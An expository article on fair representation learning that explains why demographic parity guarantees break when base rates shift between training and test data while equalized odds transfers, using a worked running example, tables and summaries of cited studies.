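# Robustness of fair representations when the link between target and sensitive attribute changes

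## Fair representations and the assumption that test data resemble training data

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies whether models treat groups of people alike. A sensitive attribute A, such as sex, race or age band, defines the groups and should not drive predictions. The model uses an input X, such as a table row, a text or an X-ray image, to predict a target Y, for instance whether a borrower will repay or a patient has a disease. Some methods make a model fair by adjusting its final decisions. Fair representation learning acts earlier, turning each input into a set of numbers that carries as little information as possible about A. Anyone can then train a classifier on those numbers.

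Most of these methods assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). In practice, the two distributions often differ. The difference most directly relevant to fairness is a dependence shift, in which the strength or direction of the association between Y and A changes between training and test data.

### Representations and their later users

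A representation R is the output of a function applied to the input, R = f(X). In a neural network, R is usually the activations of one of the later layers, and a classifier turns it into a prediction Ŷ. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) aims at average accuracy with no fairness term, so it does nothing to keep information about the sensitive attribute A out of R. For example, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that several groups have recovered patients' demographics from the representations of medical imaging models that nobody had trained to predict them.

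Deleting the column that holds A does not solve the problem, because other columns also contain information about A. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of ZIP codes, which reveal a good deal about ethnicity in the United States.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed an encoding that removes whatever identifies members of the protected group and keeps as much of the other information as it can. They intended the encoding to be reused. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, builds it, and vendors then train their own classifiers on it for their own purposes. The encoding is supposed to make those classifiers fair. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, imagine an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accuracy, and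 a hostile one, who tries to discriminate. If even the hostile vendor cannot infer group membership from the representation R, the indifferent one will not do so by accident.

How much this is worth depends on whether the representation will have later users. Cerrato and colleagues regard the division of labour between regulator and vendor as the only remaining advantage unique to fair representations. For a single decision with a known purpose, they think better-understood methods may be preferable. *KINDER* (2026) still aims for representations that contain no protected attributes, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests reuse directly. It trained logistic regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on the same fair embedding of income data from Alabama, with gender, race and age in turn as the sensitive attribute. The embedding gave competitive trade-offs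 between fairness and accuracy with all three classifiers, although it was not fitted to the task.

### A task loss plus a weighted fairness loss

The method of Zemel and colleagues is simple enough to follow step by step. It places K prototypes v₁ to v_K in the input space and assigns each input x to them by distance d:

P(prototype k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

These K probabilities are the representation. Training moves the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three losses. The fairness loss is the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to a prototype, summed over all prototypes. The reconstruction loss is the squared error in rebuilding x from the prototypes, and the task loss penalises wrong predictions of Y.

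Later work mostly keeps this shape. Without the reconstruction term, and in the notation of Cerrato and colleagues, the objective is

(1 − γ) · L_task + γ · L_fair, with γ between 0 and 1.

At γ = 0 this is ordinary training, and increasing γ improves fairness but reduces accuracy. Ideally, L_fair would be the mutual information between R and A, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network, so methods instead use a statistical penalty, a second network trained to predict A, or a generative model that stores group information separately.

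Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, explain the trade-off by picturing the information about Y and the information about A as two regions. If Y and A are independent, the regions do not overlap, and R can keep all the information about Y and none about A. If they are dependent, some of what predicts Y also predicts A, and the weight in the objective determines how much of this overlap R keeps. Because the overlap comes from the association between Y and A in the training data, a dependence shift changes the quantity that training balanced.

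### Two fairness criteria and two kinds of independence

Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=0)

Equalized odds compares only people who share the same true target. Every group must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=0), for y = 0 and y = 1

Each criterion has a counterpart for the representation R. Marginal independence, R ⊥ A, means that R carries no information about A in the population as a whole, so P(R | A=a) = P(R) for every group a. Class-conditional independence, R ⊥ A | Y, means that R carries no information about A among examples with the same target value, so P(R | Y=y, A=a) = P(R | Y=y) for every target value y and group a.

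Suppose a classifier uses only R, and let B be the set of representations for which it gives a positive prediction. The rate of positive predictions in group a is then P(R in B | A=a). Under marginal independence this equals P(R in B), which does not depend on a, so demographic parity holds. Under class-conditional independence, the same step applied separately to Y=1 and Y=0 gives P(R in B | Y=y, A=a) = P(R in B | Y=y), which is equalized odds. This holds however the classifier works and whatever its owner wants, provided the classifier has no other access to A, either as a separate input or through a different threshold for each group.

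Real encoders achieve only approximate independence. Madras and colleagues show that, for any classifier on R, the demographic parity gap is at most the total variation distance between P(R | A=1) and P(R | A=0), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set. For equalized odds, the gaps in false positive and false negative rates add up to at most the sum of two such distances, one for each value of Y.

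The bound concerns whole distributions, so matching only some of their properties gives a weaker guarantee. When the fairness loss of Zemel and colleagues reaches zero, the groups have the same average prototype probabilities. This equalises the average score of a linear classifier, as their proof requires, but a decision tree trained on the same probabilities could still find differences between the groups. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* includes a comparison method that removes only linear correlation with A, and it predictably worked best with logistic regression, which is linear.

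Can one representation satisfy both kinds of independence? Only if groups have equal base rates, or if R is useless for predicting Y. A group's base rate is its share of positive targets, P(Y=1 | A=a). Suppose positives look alike in both groups, negatives look alike too, and the two classes differ from each other. A group with more positives then has more positive-looking representations, so its overall distribution of R must differ. Parikh and colleagues measured the conflict on a tabular benchmark named Dutch:

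| Training | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Towards marginal independence | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Towards class-conditional independence | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Each kind of independence delivered its own criterion. Marginal independence, though, left equalized odds far worse than ordinary training had.

### The base-rate gap, the correlation and a running example

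The natural measure of the association between Y and A is the base-rate gap,

c = P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0).

Some papers report the correlation ρ of Y and A instead. For two variables that take only the values 0 and 1, the one follows from the other. Write p for P(A=1), and b₁ and b₀ for the two base rates. The covariance is P(Y=1, A=1) − P(Y=1)P(A=1), and since P(Y=1) = p·b₁ + (1−p)·b₀, it becomes

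p·b₁ − p·(p·b₁ + (1−p)·b₀) = p(1−p)(b₁ − b₀) = P(A=1)P(A=0) · c.

Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(P(A=1)P(A=0)) and √(P(Y=1)P(Y=0)), gives

ρ = c · √( P(A=1)P(A=0) / (P(Y=1)P(Y=0)) ).

As long as the group shares and the overall share of positives stay fixed, the square root is a constant and ρ is proportional to c. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove this proportionality in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* and build their method on it. When those shares change, the ratio of ρ to c can change too. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 0.55 and 0.45, both c and ρ are 0.1. If the base rates are instead 0.11 and 0.01, c is still 0.1 but ρ is about 0.21.

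A small example will serve throughout. Two groups are equally large. In the training data their base rates are 0.7 and 0.3, and in the test data both are 0.5. Per thousand people:

| | Group 1, Y=1 | Group 1, Y=0 | Group 0, Y=1 | Group 0, Y=0 | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 0.4 |
| Test | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

Half the people are positive in both data sets, so the square root equals 1 and ρ = c. The distribution of inputs within each of the four cells is the same in training and at test, and only the sizes of the cells change. Monitoring only the size of each group and the overall share of positives would not reveal this change. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds in both data sets because it makes no errors. In training, however, it predicts positive for 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, so the demographic parity gap is 0.4, while at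 test the gap is zero.

### Where the i.i.d. assumption enters

Every term in the training objective is an average over training data. Whether R and A are independent also depends on the population, so the same encoder can make them independent in one population but not in another. Zemel and colleagues argue that R hides the group if the fairness loss is small at test time. Under the i.i.d. assumption, a small training loss gives good reason to expect a small test loss, given enough data. Without that assumption, the condition needs separate support, which researchers have mostly not provided. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, observe that many fairness practices were not designed with shifts in mind. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) still described identical training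 and test distributions as the typical assumption of traditional fair methods.

Base rates change for ordinary reasons, such as new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better or a new contraceptive pill that affects women but not men, both of which Parikh and colleagues mention. Sometimes the training data are flawed instead. Maity and colleagues analyse a sample that is missing some of the positive examples from a disadvantaged group.

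Depending on the goal, a shift between training and test data is either a nuisance or the problem to be solved. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, find three goals mixed together in the literature: equal rates between groups, the best accuracy for each group on i.i.d. test data, and good performance on unbiased test data after training on biased data. Researchers have used fair representations for all three, often without saying which. An i.i.d. benchmark cannot test the third, because its test set has the same bias as its training set. The running example is a case of the third goal if we treat the training gap of 0.4 as the bias.

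### Kinds of shift and their conflicting names

The survey and *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization Under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) list the same five basic shifts. Their definitions mostly state only what changes, so the third column adds what authors usually hold fixed.

| Shift | What changes | What usually stays fixed | In the running example? |
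|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Distribution of X | Y given X | X changes as a rule, but Y given X need not stay fixed |
| Label | Overall share of positives, P(Y=1) | X given Y | No |
| Concept | Y given X | Distribution of X | Y given X changes if X reveals the group |
| Demographic | Group shares, P(A) | X and Y given A | No |
| Dependence | Y given A, or A given Y | P(A) in the former case, P(Y) in the latter | Yes, in both forms |

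These categories can overlap, as the last column shows. A single change in the sizes of the four cells can alter both the distribution of X and the relation of Y to X.

Roh and colleagues call any change in ρ a "correlation shift". Zhao and colleagues use the term "dependence shift" and note that it is also called correlation shift, but the two formal definitions differ slightly. If both base rates in the running example rise by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0.4, the distribution of Y given A changes while P(A) does not, so this is a dependence shift under the table's definition. However, the gap c is still 0.4, and ρ rises only from 0.40 to 0.41, so it is safer to check c than to rely on the name of the shift.

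*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) introduces the term "group-conditional prior probability shift" for a shift in which base rates may change by different amounts in different groups, but the distribution of X given Y and A stays fixed. Proofs rely heavily on that extra condition. The running example meets it, but a hospital whose base rates change in the same week that it installs a new scanner probably does not, even though its data still show a dependence shift.

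"Subpopulation shift" is the easiest of these terms to misread, because papers define it differently. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, use it to mean that only the group shares change and everything within a group stays fixed, which makes it another name for demographic shift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use it for changes in the shares of subpopulations that may be defined by attribute and label together, so it also covers spurious correlations, rare attributes and rare classes. The running example is a subpopulation shift only in this broader sense. Maity and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Their first theorem assumes that a model's average loss within each group is the same at test as in training, which generally fails in the running example because group 1 goes from 70% positive to 50%. Their later results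 can instead assume that the average loss stays the same within each combination of group and target, which is true in the running example.

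## Why a fairness guarantee fails when base rates change, and which criterion survives

Asiaee and Aryan open with the example of a hospital that trains a diagnostic model on data from 2019 and tunes it to satisfy equalized odds. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group but not in the others. Whether the unchanged model is still fair depends on the fairness criterion. The answer is exact under the group-conditional prior probability shift described above, in which base rates change and P(X | Y, A) stays fixed.

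### How a group's acceptance rate follows its base rate

Write TPR_a and FPR_a for the true and false positive rates in group a, and b_a for its base rate. The group's acceptance rate is the share of its members who receive a positive prediction. It consists of accepted positives and accepted negatives:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = b_a · TPR_a + (1 − b_a) · FPR_a = FPR_a + b_a · (TPR_a − FPR_a)

A fixed classifier accepts a fixed set of inputs. TPR_a is the probability that an input drawn from P(X | Y=1, A=a) falls in that set, and FPR_a is the same probability for P(X | Y=0, A=a). Both rates therefore stay the same as long as these two distributions do. Asiaee and Aryan prove this as a lemma for any score and any threshold, including thresholds that differ between groups. Only the base rate in the formula can then change, and the acceptance rate changes linearly with it, with slope TPR_a − FPR_a.

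That slope also measures how well the classifier separates positives from negatives. It is 0 for a classifier that ignores its input and 1 for a perfect one, so the acceptance rates of a classifier that separates them better change more with base rates.

Equalized odds compares TPR₁ with TPR₀ and FPR₁ with FPR₀. No base rate enters, so the gap at test equals the gap in training, whether or not it was zero. The group shares P(A) may change too without affecting this. Demographic parity compares acceptance rates. If the base rates change by Δb₁ and Δb₀, the difference between the two acceptance rates changes by

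Δb₁ · (TPR₁ − FPR₁) − Δb₀ · (TPR₀ − FPR₀),

and satisfying parity in training does nothing to make this zero.

Asiaee and Aryan checked the algebra on synthetic data with training base rates of 0.3 and 0.5. They kept the classifier fixed and varied the two groups' test base rates in opposite directions between 0.1 and 0.7. The equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03. The demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to more than 0.2, close to what the formula predicts from rates estimated on the training data. Because they built the data to keep P(X | Y, A) fixed, the experiment confirms the derivation but does not show how often real data behave this way.

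Adult, a census dataset on income, was also resampled to several pairs of base rates. An unadapted classifier had a parity gap of 0.216 at base rates of 0.08 and 0.45, 0.189 at 0.15 and 0.40, and 0.149 at 0.20 and 0.25. In the last case, the base rates differ by only 0.05, which can account for at most 0.05 of the parity gap. The rest must come from unequal error rates, so equal base rates alone do not produce parity.

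### The running example, worked through

The base rates in training are 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, and at test they are 0.5 in both groups. A parity rule has a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.15 in group 1, and a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.35 in group 0. In training it accepts 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 50% of group 1 and 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 50% of group 0. An equal-error rule has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.24 in both groups.

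| | Parity rule, training | Parity rule, test | Equal-error rule, training | Equal-error rule, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, group 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Acceptance rate, group 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Gap in TPR and in FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Share of accepted who are positive, group 1 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
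| Share of accepted who are positive, group 0 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The two rules could use the same underlying score. All three pairs of rates lie, to within rounding, on the ROC curve (TPR plotted against FPR as the threshold varies) of a normally distributed score whose mean is 1.42 standard deviations higher for positives than for negatives. With this score, the equal-error rule would use one threshold for everyone. The parity rule would use a stricter threshold for group 1 and a looser one for group 0, exactly offsetting the training gap of 0.4. At test the gap is gone but the thresholds still differ, so the parity rule disadvantages group 1.

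Roh and colleagues observed the same failure in a trained model. They trained for demographic parity on 2,000 synthetic examples using FairBatch, which adjusts each group's share of the training batches. When the test data had half the base-rate gap of the training data, one group's acceptance rate differed from the overall rate by 0.048. When they trained on the test distribution instead, the difference was 0.003. When the test data had a tenth of the original training gap, the difference rose to 0.108.

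Equalized odds can also keep a model's average loss stable, as the accuracy row of the table illustrates. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove that a model whose scores are independent of A given Y has the same average loss however the association between Y and A changes, provided that P(X | Y, A) and the overall share of positives stay fixed. The average loss is a weighted sum of the losses in the four combinations of target and group. Because the independence makes the loss the same for both groups within each target value, changing the groups' shares within a target value doesn't change the average loss. They also prove that the best predictor with this stability violates demographic parity whenever Y and A are dependent and its average score differs between positives and negatives.

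Their experiment used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute. By leaving out many healthy women, they made 90% of the pneumonia patients women and 90% of the healthy patients men. Since 30% of all patients were ill, the base rates were about 0.79 for women and 0.05 for men. They then tested on six datasets in which the association between sex and pneumonia ranged from slightly stronger than in training to fully reversed. An ordinary network did best under the training association and deteriorated quickly as the association weakened. A network with a penalty for marginal dependence learned to use sex in the opposite direction, the same overcorrection as in the parity rule. Across the models they compared, a more stable loss went with smaller equalized odds gaps but not with smaller parity gaps.

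### When parity can hold at two sets of base rates

Perhaps a better-designed classifier could satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change. Asiaee and Aryan prove that it can do so only if

Δb₀ · (TPR₀ − FPR₀) = Δb₁ · (TPR₁ − FPR₁).

The proof is to subtract the equality of acceptance rates under the old base rates from the same equality under the new ones. The separate FPR terms cancel, which leaves this equation. An uninformative classifier satisfies it because both slopes are zero. An informative one satisfies it only by coincidence, since the changes in base rates must be in exactly the inverse ratio of the slopes. Growth by the same factor in both groups is not enough, although a remark in the paper lists it as a safe case. If base rates of 0.5 and 0.25 both grow by a fifth, they rise by 0.1 and 0.05, and an informative classifier with equal slopes no longer satisfies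 parity.

The signs of the base-rate changes are often enough to tell whether parity can hold. In the running example, one base rate falls and the other rises. A classifier that beats chance in both groups has two positive slopes, which cannot satisfy the equation in this case, so it cannot keep parity. If instead both base rates rise by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0.4, the parity rule keeps parity because its slope is 0.5 in each group, so both acceptance rates go from 0.50 to 0.55. With equal slopes, the difference in acceptance rates changes by the slope times the change in the base-rate gap c.

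Someone who has to plan ahead will rarely know the future base rates but may be able to say how far they could move. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove that with two groups the parity gap grows by at most

|Δb₁| · |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + |Δb₀| · |TPR₀ − FPR₀|.

For the parity rule, the bound is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the growth in the table. The bound doesn't depend on the direction of the changes. When both base rates rise by 0.1, it allows growth of 0.1, but the true change is zero. Chen and colleagues read the result as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the transfer of fairness, because a more accurate classifier has steeper slopes. That reading applies to demographic parity but not to equalized odds, which transfers at any level of accuracy.

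### Predictive parity drifts as well

Predictive parity requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in every group. The relevant quantity is the positive predictive value, which by Bayes' rule is

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a) = b_a · TPR_a / (b_a · TPR_a + (1 − b_a) · FPR_a).

Predictive value depends nonlinearly on the base rate, which appears in both the numerator and denominator of its formula. With a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.24, raising the base rate from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the predictive value from 0.76 to 0.79, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the predictive value from 0.14 to 0.26. The same change in base rate therefore has a much larger effect when the disease is rare.

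Asiaee and Aryan prove an impossibility result for predictive parity too, with a nonlinear condition on the base rates that is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted person is truly positive equal the group's base-rate odds, b_a/(1 − b_a), times TPR_a/FPR_a. If the classifier stays the same, predictive parity can hold before and after only if the ratio between the two groups' base-rate odds does not change. In the running example that ratio falls from (7/3)/(3/7), about 5.4, to 1, so a classifier that satisfied predictive parity in training would violate it at test unless it made no false positive errors.

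### Satisfying both criteria at once

Under exact equalized odds, the acceptance rates differ by c · (TPR − FPR), where c is the difference between the base rates. For the equal-error rule in training, this is 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the predictor is useless (TPR = FPR), the same two cases given earlier for representations.

Roh and colleagues prove a version for approximate fairness. Suppose that the acceptance rates, the true positive rates and the false positive rates each differ between groups by at most ε. Then

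|c| · |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε,

where the rates may come from either group. To see this, replace group 1's TPR and FPR by those of group 0 in the formula for its acceptance rate. Each replacement changes a rate by at most ε, and the weights b₁ and 1 − b₁ add up to 1, so the acceptance rate moves by at most ε. The difference between the groups is then exactly c · (TPR₀ − FPR₀), and it can be no larger than the original ε plus the ε from the replacement.

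In the training data of the running example, a developer who wants all these gaps to be at most 0.05 must accept a slope of at most 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, less than half that of the equal-error rule. In the test data c is zero, so the inequality imposes no limit. A developer who tunes a compromise on the training data may therefore give up accuracy to resolve a conflict that doesn't exist at deployment, or may find that a compromise that was easily achievable in training becomes impossible if c grows.

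### From classifiers to representations

Asiaee and Aryan state their lemma for scores, which are single numbers, but their proof works for any fixed function of the input. Parikh and colleagues extend the lemma to whole representations. If P(X | Y, A) and the encoder f both stay fixed, then P(R | Y, A) stays fixed too, where R = f(X). Class-conditional independence depends only on P(R | Y, A), so if it holds before the base rates change, it still holds afterward.

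Marginal independence concerns P(R | A), which is a mixture over the two target values:

P(R | A=a) = b_a · P(R | Y=1, A=a) + (1 − b_a) · P(R | Y=0, A=a)

Training for marginal independence adjusts the four component distributions so that the two mixtures are equal at the training base rates. When the base rates change, the components' weights change too, so the mixtures generally differ.

For example, suppose the representation R is a single bit, equal to the decision of one of the two rules in the table. With the parity rule's bit, the best probe guesses a person's group correctly 50% of the time in training, which is chance, and 60% of the time at test. With the equal-error rule's bit, it is right 60% of the time in training and 50% at test. An auditor who ran the probe only on training data would approve the parity rule's bit and reject the equal-error rule's bit, while an auditor who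 ran it on test data would do the opposite.

The same subtraction extends the impossibility theorem to representations. For any set B of representations, P(R in B | Y=1, A=a) replaces TPR_a and P(R in B | Y=0, A=a) replaces FPR_a. If marginal independence holds at both sets of base rates, the equation must hold for every B. In the running example, the slope for each B in group 1 would then be the negative of its slope in group 0. Values of R that indicate a positive in one group would indicate a negative in the other, so no classifier using only R could beat chance in both groups.

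Class-conditional independence still holds when base rates change, which is more useful for a representation that others will build on than for a single classifier. The guarantee covers every predictor built on R, as *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) also notes, so only the encoder has to stay fixed. A vendor can train a new classifier on R after the base rates have changed, and it will still satisfy equalized odds if it has no other access to A.

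Real encoders leave some dependence between the representation and the sensitive attribute, and this remaining dependence carries over when base rates change. Madras and colleagues bound the equalized odds gap using the distance between the groups' representations within each target value, which base rates do not affect. The corresponding distance for demographic parity, between the groups' overall representations, can grow. Each group adds at most the change in its base rate times the distance between the representations of its positives and negatives. That distance is large in any representation that predicts Y well.

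Training towards class-conditional independence can also leave a good deal of dependence. On Communities and Crime, a tabular benchmark, Parikh and colleagues measured an equalized odds gap of 0.28 after this training, compared with 0.20 after ordinary training. On Adult, it reduced the gap from 0.28 to 0.08. A developer therefore has to measure the gap before relying on its stability.

### When the inputs change too

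All of this depends on P(X | Y, A) staying fixed. Makar and D'Amour give a causal reason to expect this in problems where the target and the group cause the input. For example, pneumonia and sex both affect a chest X-ray, but admitting more women with pneumonia does not change how pneumonia looks in a woman. The target and the group can also interact strongly, as when heart disease looks very different in a child's electrocardiogram than in an adult's. Such an interaction changes their result about the best stable predictor, but equalized odds still transfers.

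When the input causes the target, parity can instead survive a change in base rates while equalized odds fails. Suppose people with high, middle and low incomes repay loans with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and a lender accepts the first two classes. In one group, the shares of the three classes change from 50, 20 and 30% to 20, 50 and 30%, while nothing changes in the other group. The lender still accepts 70% of the first group, so if parity held before, it still holds. But the first group's base rate has fallen from 0.56 to 0.47, and its false positive rate has risen from 0.45 to 0.55, so a classifier that satisfied equalized odds before the change no longer does. This happens because the mix of incomes has changed among people who repay and among people who do not, even though the probability of repayment at each income is the same.

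Even in medicine, P(X | Y=1, A) can change along with the base rate. If new diagnostic criteria raise a group's base rate by including milder cases, the group's positive patients are less severely ill on average than before. Parikh and colleagues point out that differences in severity between groups also cause problems without any shift. If diseased patients in one group are more severely ill than those in the other, class-conditional independence forces the encoder to give patients of different severity the same representation.

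Chen and colleagues checked how well the assumption describes real data, using about 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey with income above $50,000 as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute. Within states, the target shifted far more than any input between 2014 and 2018, but between states, several inputs shifted far more than the target. They concluded that changes over time roughly resembled a shift in base rates and that differences between places did not. For the changes over time, their bound overestimated the growth of the parity gap but had the right order of magnitude.

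Medical data from two sites can violate every condition at once. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) state in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* that the demographic parity gap carries over if P(X | A) is the same at both sites, and the equalized odds gap carries over if P(X | Y, A) is the same. They trained a model for skin conditions on cases from two US states and tested it in Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The sites differed in age distribution and in how often some conditions occurred at a given age and sex. The images also differed, even for patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis. Among women over 65 with one common diagnosis, the median case had three photographs in the US data and five in Colombia.

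They found a milder failure within one hospital system, when they moved a model that predicts long stays from general to cardiac intensive care units. The accuracy gap between the sexes rose from 1 to 2.7 points, and patients aged 45 to 64 went from underserved to overserved. These are differences in accuracy rather than equalized odds gaps, so they can change when only the base rates change. But the skin data contain direct evidence that the images themselves changed, so the invariance theorem could not be relied on there. Four years later, Asiaee and Aryan still list guarantees under an approximate version of their condition as future work.

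### When the labels are biased

Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded target, which may not be the outcome that matters. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studies tools trained on rearrests to predict reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same offence, a tool with equal error rates across groups for rearrest can still have unequal error rates for reoffending.

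Biased labels can also undo the transfer. Suppose the records mislabel 20% of the true positives in group 0 as negatives, regardless of their inputs. The recorded negatives in group 0 then include some true positives, whom the equal-error rule accepts at the higher rate of 0.76. This raises the group's recorded FPR to 0.28 in training and to 0.33 at test, where group 0 has more positives and therefore more mislabeled ones. The true FPR is 0.24 in both cases. An auditor would see an equalized odds gap appear in training and widen at test, although the rule's true error rates are equal across groups and the mislabeling rate has not changed.

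The recorded TPR stays at 0.76 because the positives who remain on record are a random sample of all positives. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) builds on this asymmetry with a model of biased labelling in which equalized odds on the biased data rules out the most accurate classifier. Equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, can recover that classifier if the bias is not too strong.

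Such reasoning needs an assumption about who the hidden positives are. Fogliato and colleagues avoid this by computing the full range of true error rates compatible with a given amount of label bias. They applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, which has a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. A common defence attributes the difference to unequal rates of rearrest. For simplicity, they assumed that the records of black defendants were accurate and that white defendants reoffend just as often, but some are not rearrested. For most ways of dividing these hidden offenders between high and low scores, the disparities were larger than the recorded ones.

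### When the purpose calls for parity

The stability of equalized odds is a reason to prefer it, but not a decisive one. Equalized odds takes the recorded targets as given. If past discrimination has left one group with fewer positives, a classifier with equal error rates carries that difference into its predictions, both before and after a shift. Demographic parity instead requires predictions to be independent of group, which *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes as non-conservative because it often forces a change in the status quo. Someone who wants to change the distribution of opportunities may therefore choose demographic parity, even though its guarantee can fail when base rates change.

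Other organisations must satisfy parity. Asiaee and Aryan trace the motivation for parity to anti-discrimination law and the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it affects groups unequally. An organisation bound to parity has to track each group's base rate after deployment and reset its thresholds when the rates change. It can use the acceptance-rate formula to forecast a violation from estimated base rates, before it has collected enough decisions to observe one.

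## Measuring how the dependence differs between datasets

An organisation needs each group's current base rate to forecast a parity violation. It cannot get these rates from training data, because the base-rate gap c differs between years, places and types of image, and between people with recorded outcomes and people without them.

### Changes over time

Researchers often compare Adult, a set of US income records from the 1990s, with ACSIncome, a set from the 2010s that *Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the target in ACSIncome is whether a person earns more than $50,000. The data cover all fifty states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018 and include people aged 16 or over who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100.

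Roh and colleagues found that the correlation c between sex and income differs between the two datasets, and is 0.147 in ACSIncome. They trained FairBatch for demographic parity on the older records and tested it on the newer ones. One sex's acceptance rate differed from the overall rate by 0.128, compared with 0.044 when they trained on the newer data. The change in c may not explain the whole increase, because the inputs changed too.

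The gap can also change within a few years. In American Community Survey data, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) found low gender differences in many states in 2011 and larger ones by 2019.

Some of this may come from the definition of the target. A fixed threshold of $50,000 is worth less in real terms each year. Suppose that log incomes are normally distributed with the same spread in two groups, with group 0's mean 0.4 standard deviations below group 1's. When the threshold is one standard deviation above group 1's mean, 16% of group 1 and 8% of group 0 exceed it, so c is 0.08. If all incomes then grow by the same percentage until the threshold equals group 1's mean, the shares become 50% and 34%, and c rises to 0.16, although relative incomes have not changed. As with broader diagnostic criteria, P(X | Y=1, A) changes along with the base rates.

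### Differences between places

Places can differ a good deal without a dependence shift. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on Californian data to predict who has public health coverage and tested them in eight states. Coverage rates were very close across groups, but they were much lower in Florida, Georgia and Texas than in the other five states. The paper's method had the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) in those five states but did poorly in the other three. Someone who monitored only c could have missed the change, so both base rates are worth recording as well as their difference.

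Police records from New York show differences within a single city. *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (2024) treats each borough as a separate domain and compares black people with everyone else in stops from 2009 and 2010. On its measure of demographic disparity, where higher means less fair, the Bronx scores 0.74, Queens 0.68 and Staten Island 0.65. These scores rank the boroughs but are not values of c.

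### Differences between image domains

In many image benchmarks, researchers have created the shift themselves. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where the correlation between digit label and background differs across three domains. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead collects 100,000 facial images in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and most of the art and sketches come from web searches. At least three people labelled each image, and the majority label was used.

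For pairs of attributes in each domain, Lin and colleagues computed the absolute correlation and the disparate impact, which is the smaller base rate divided by the larger:

DI = min(b₁/b₀, b₀/b₁)

By a common rule of thumb, data with a DI of at least 0.8 count as fair. In the running example, DI is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 in training and 1 at test. Lin and colleagues report that these measures differ substantially between the four styles.

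Neither DI nor the absolute correlation records the direction of the association. Swapping the base rates in the running example would change c from 0.4 to −0.4 but leave DI at 0.43 and the absolute correlation at 0.4. This reversal is about the worst thing that can happen to a model that relies on A, yet it would not show up in either measure. DI is also a ratio, so base rates of 0.02 and 0.01 give a DI of 0.5 even though c is only 0.01. Anyone who uses this dataset to study dependence shift should compute the signed c for each style from the published labels.

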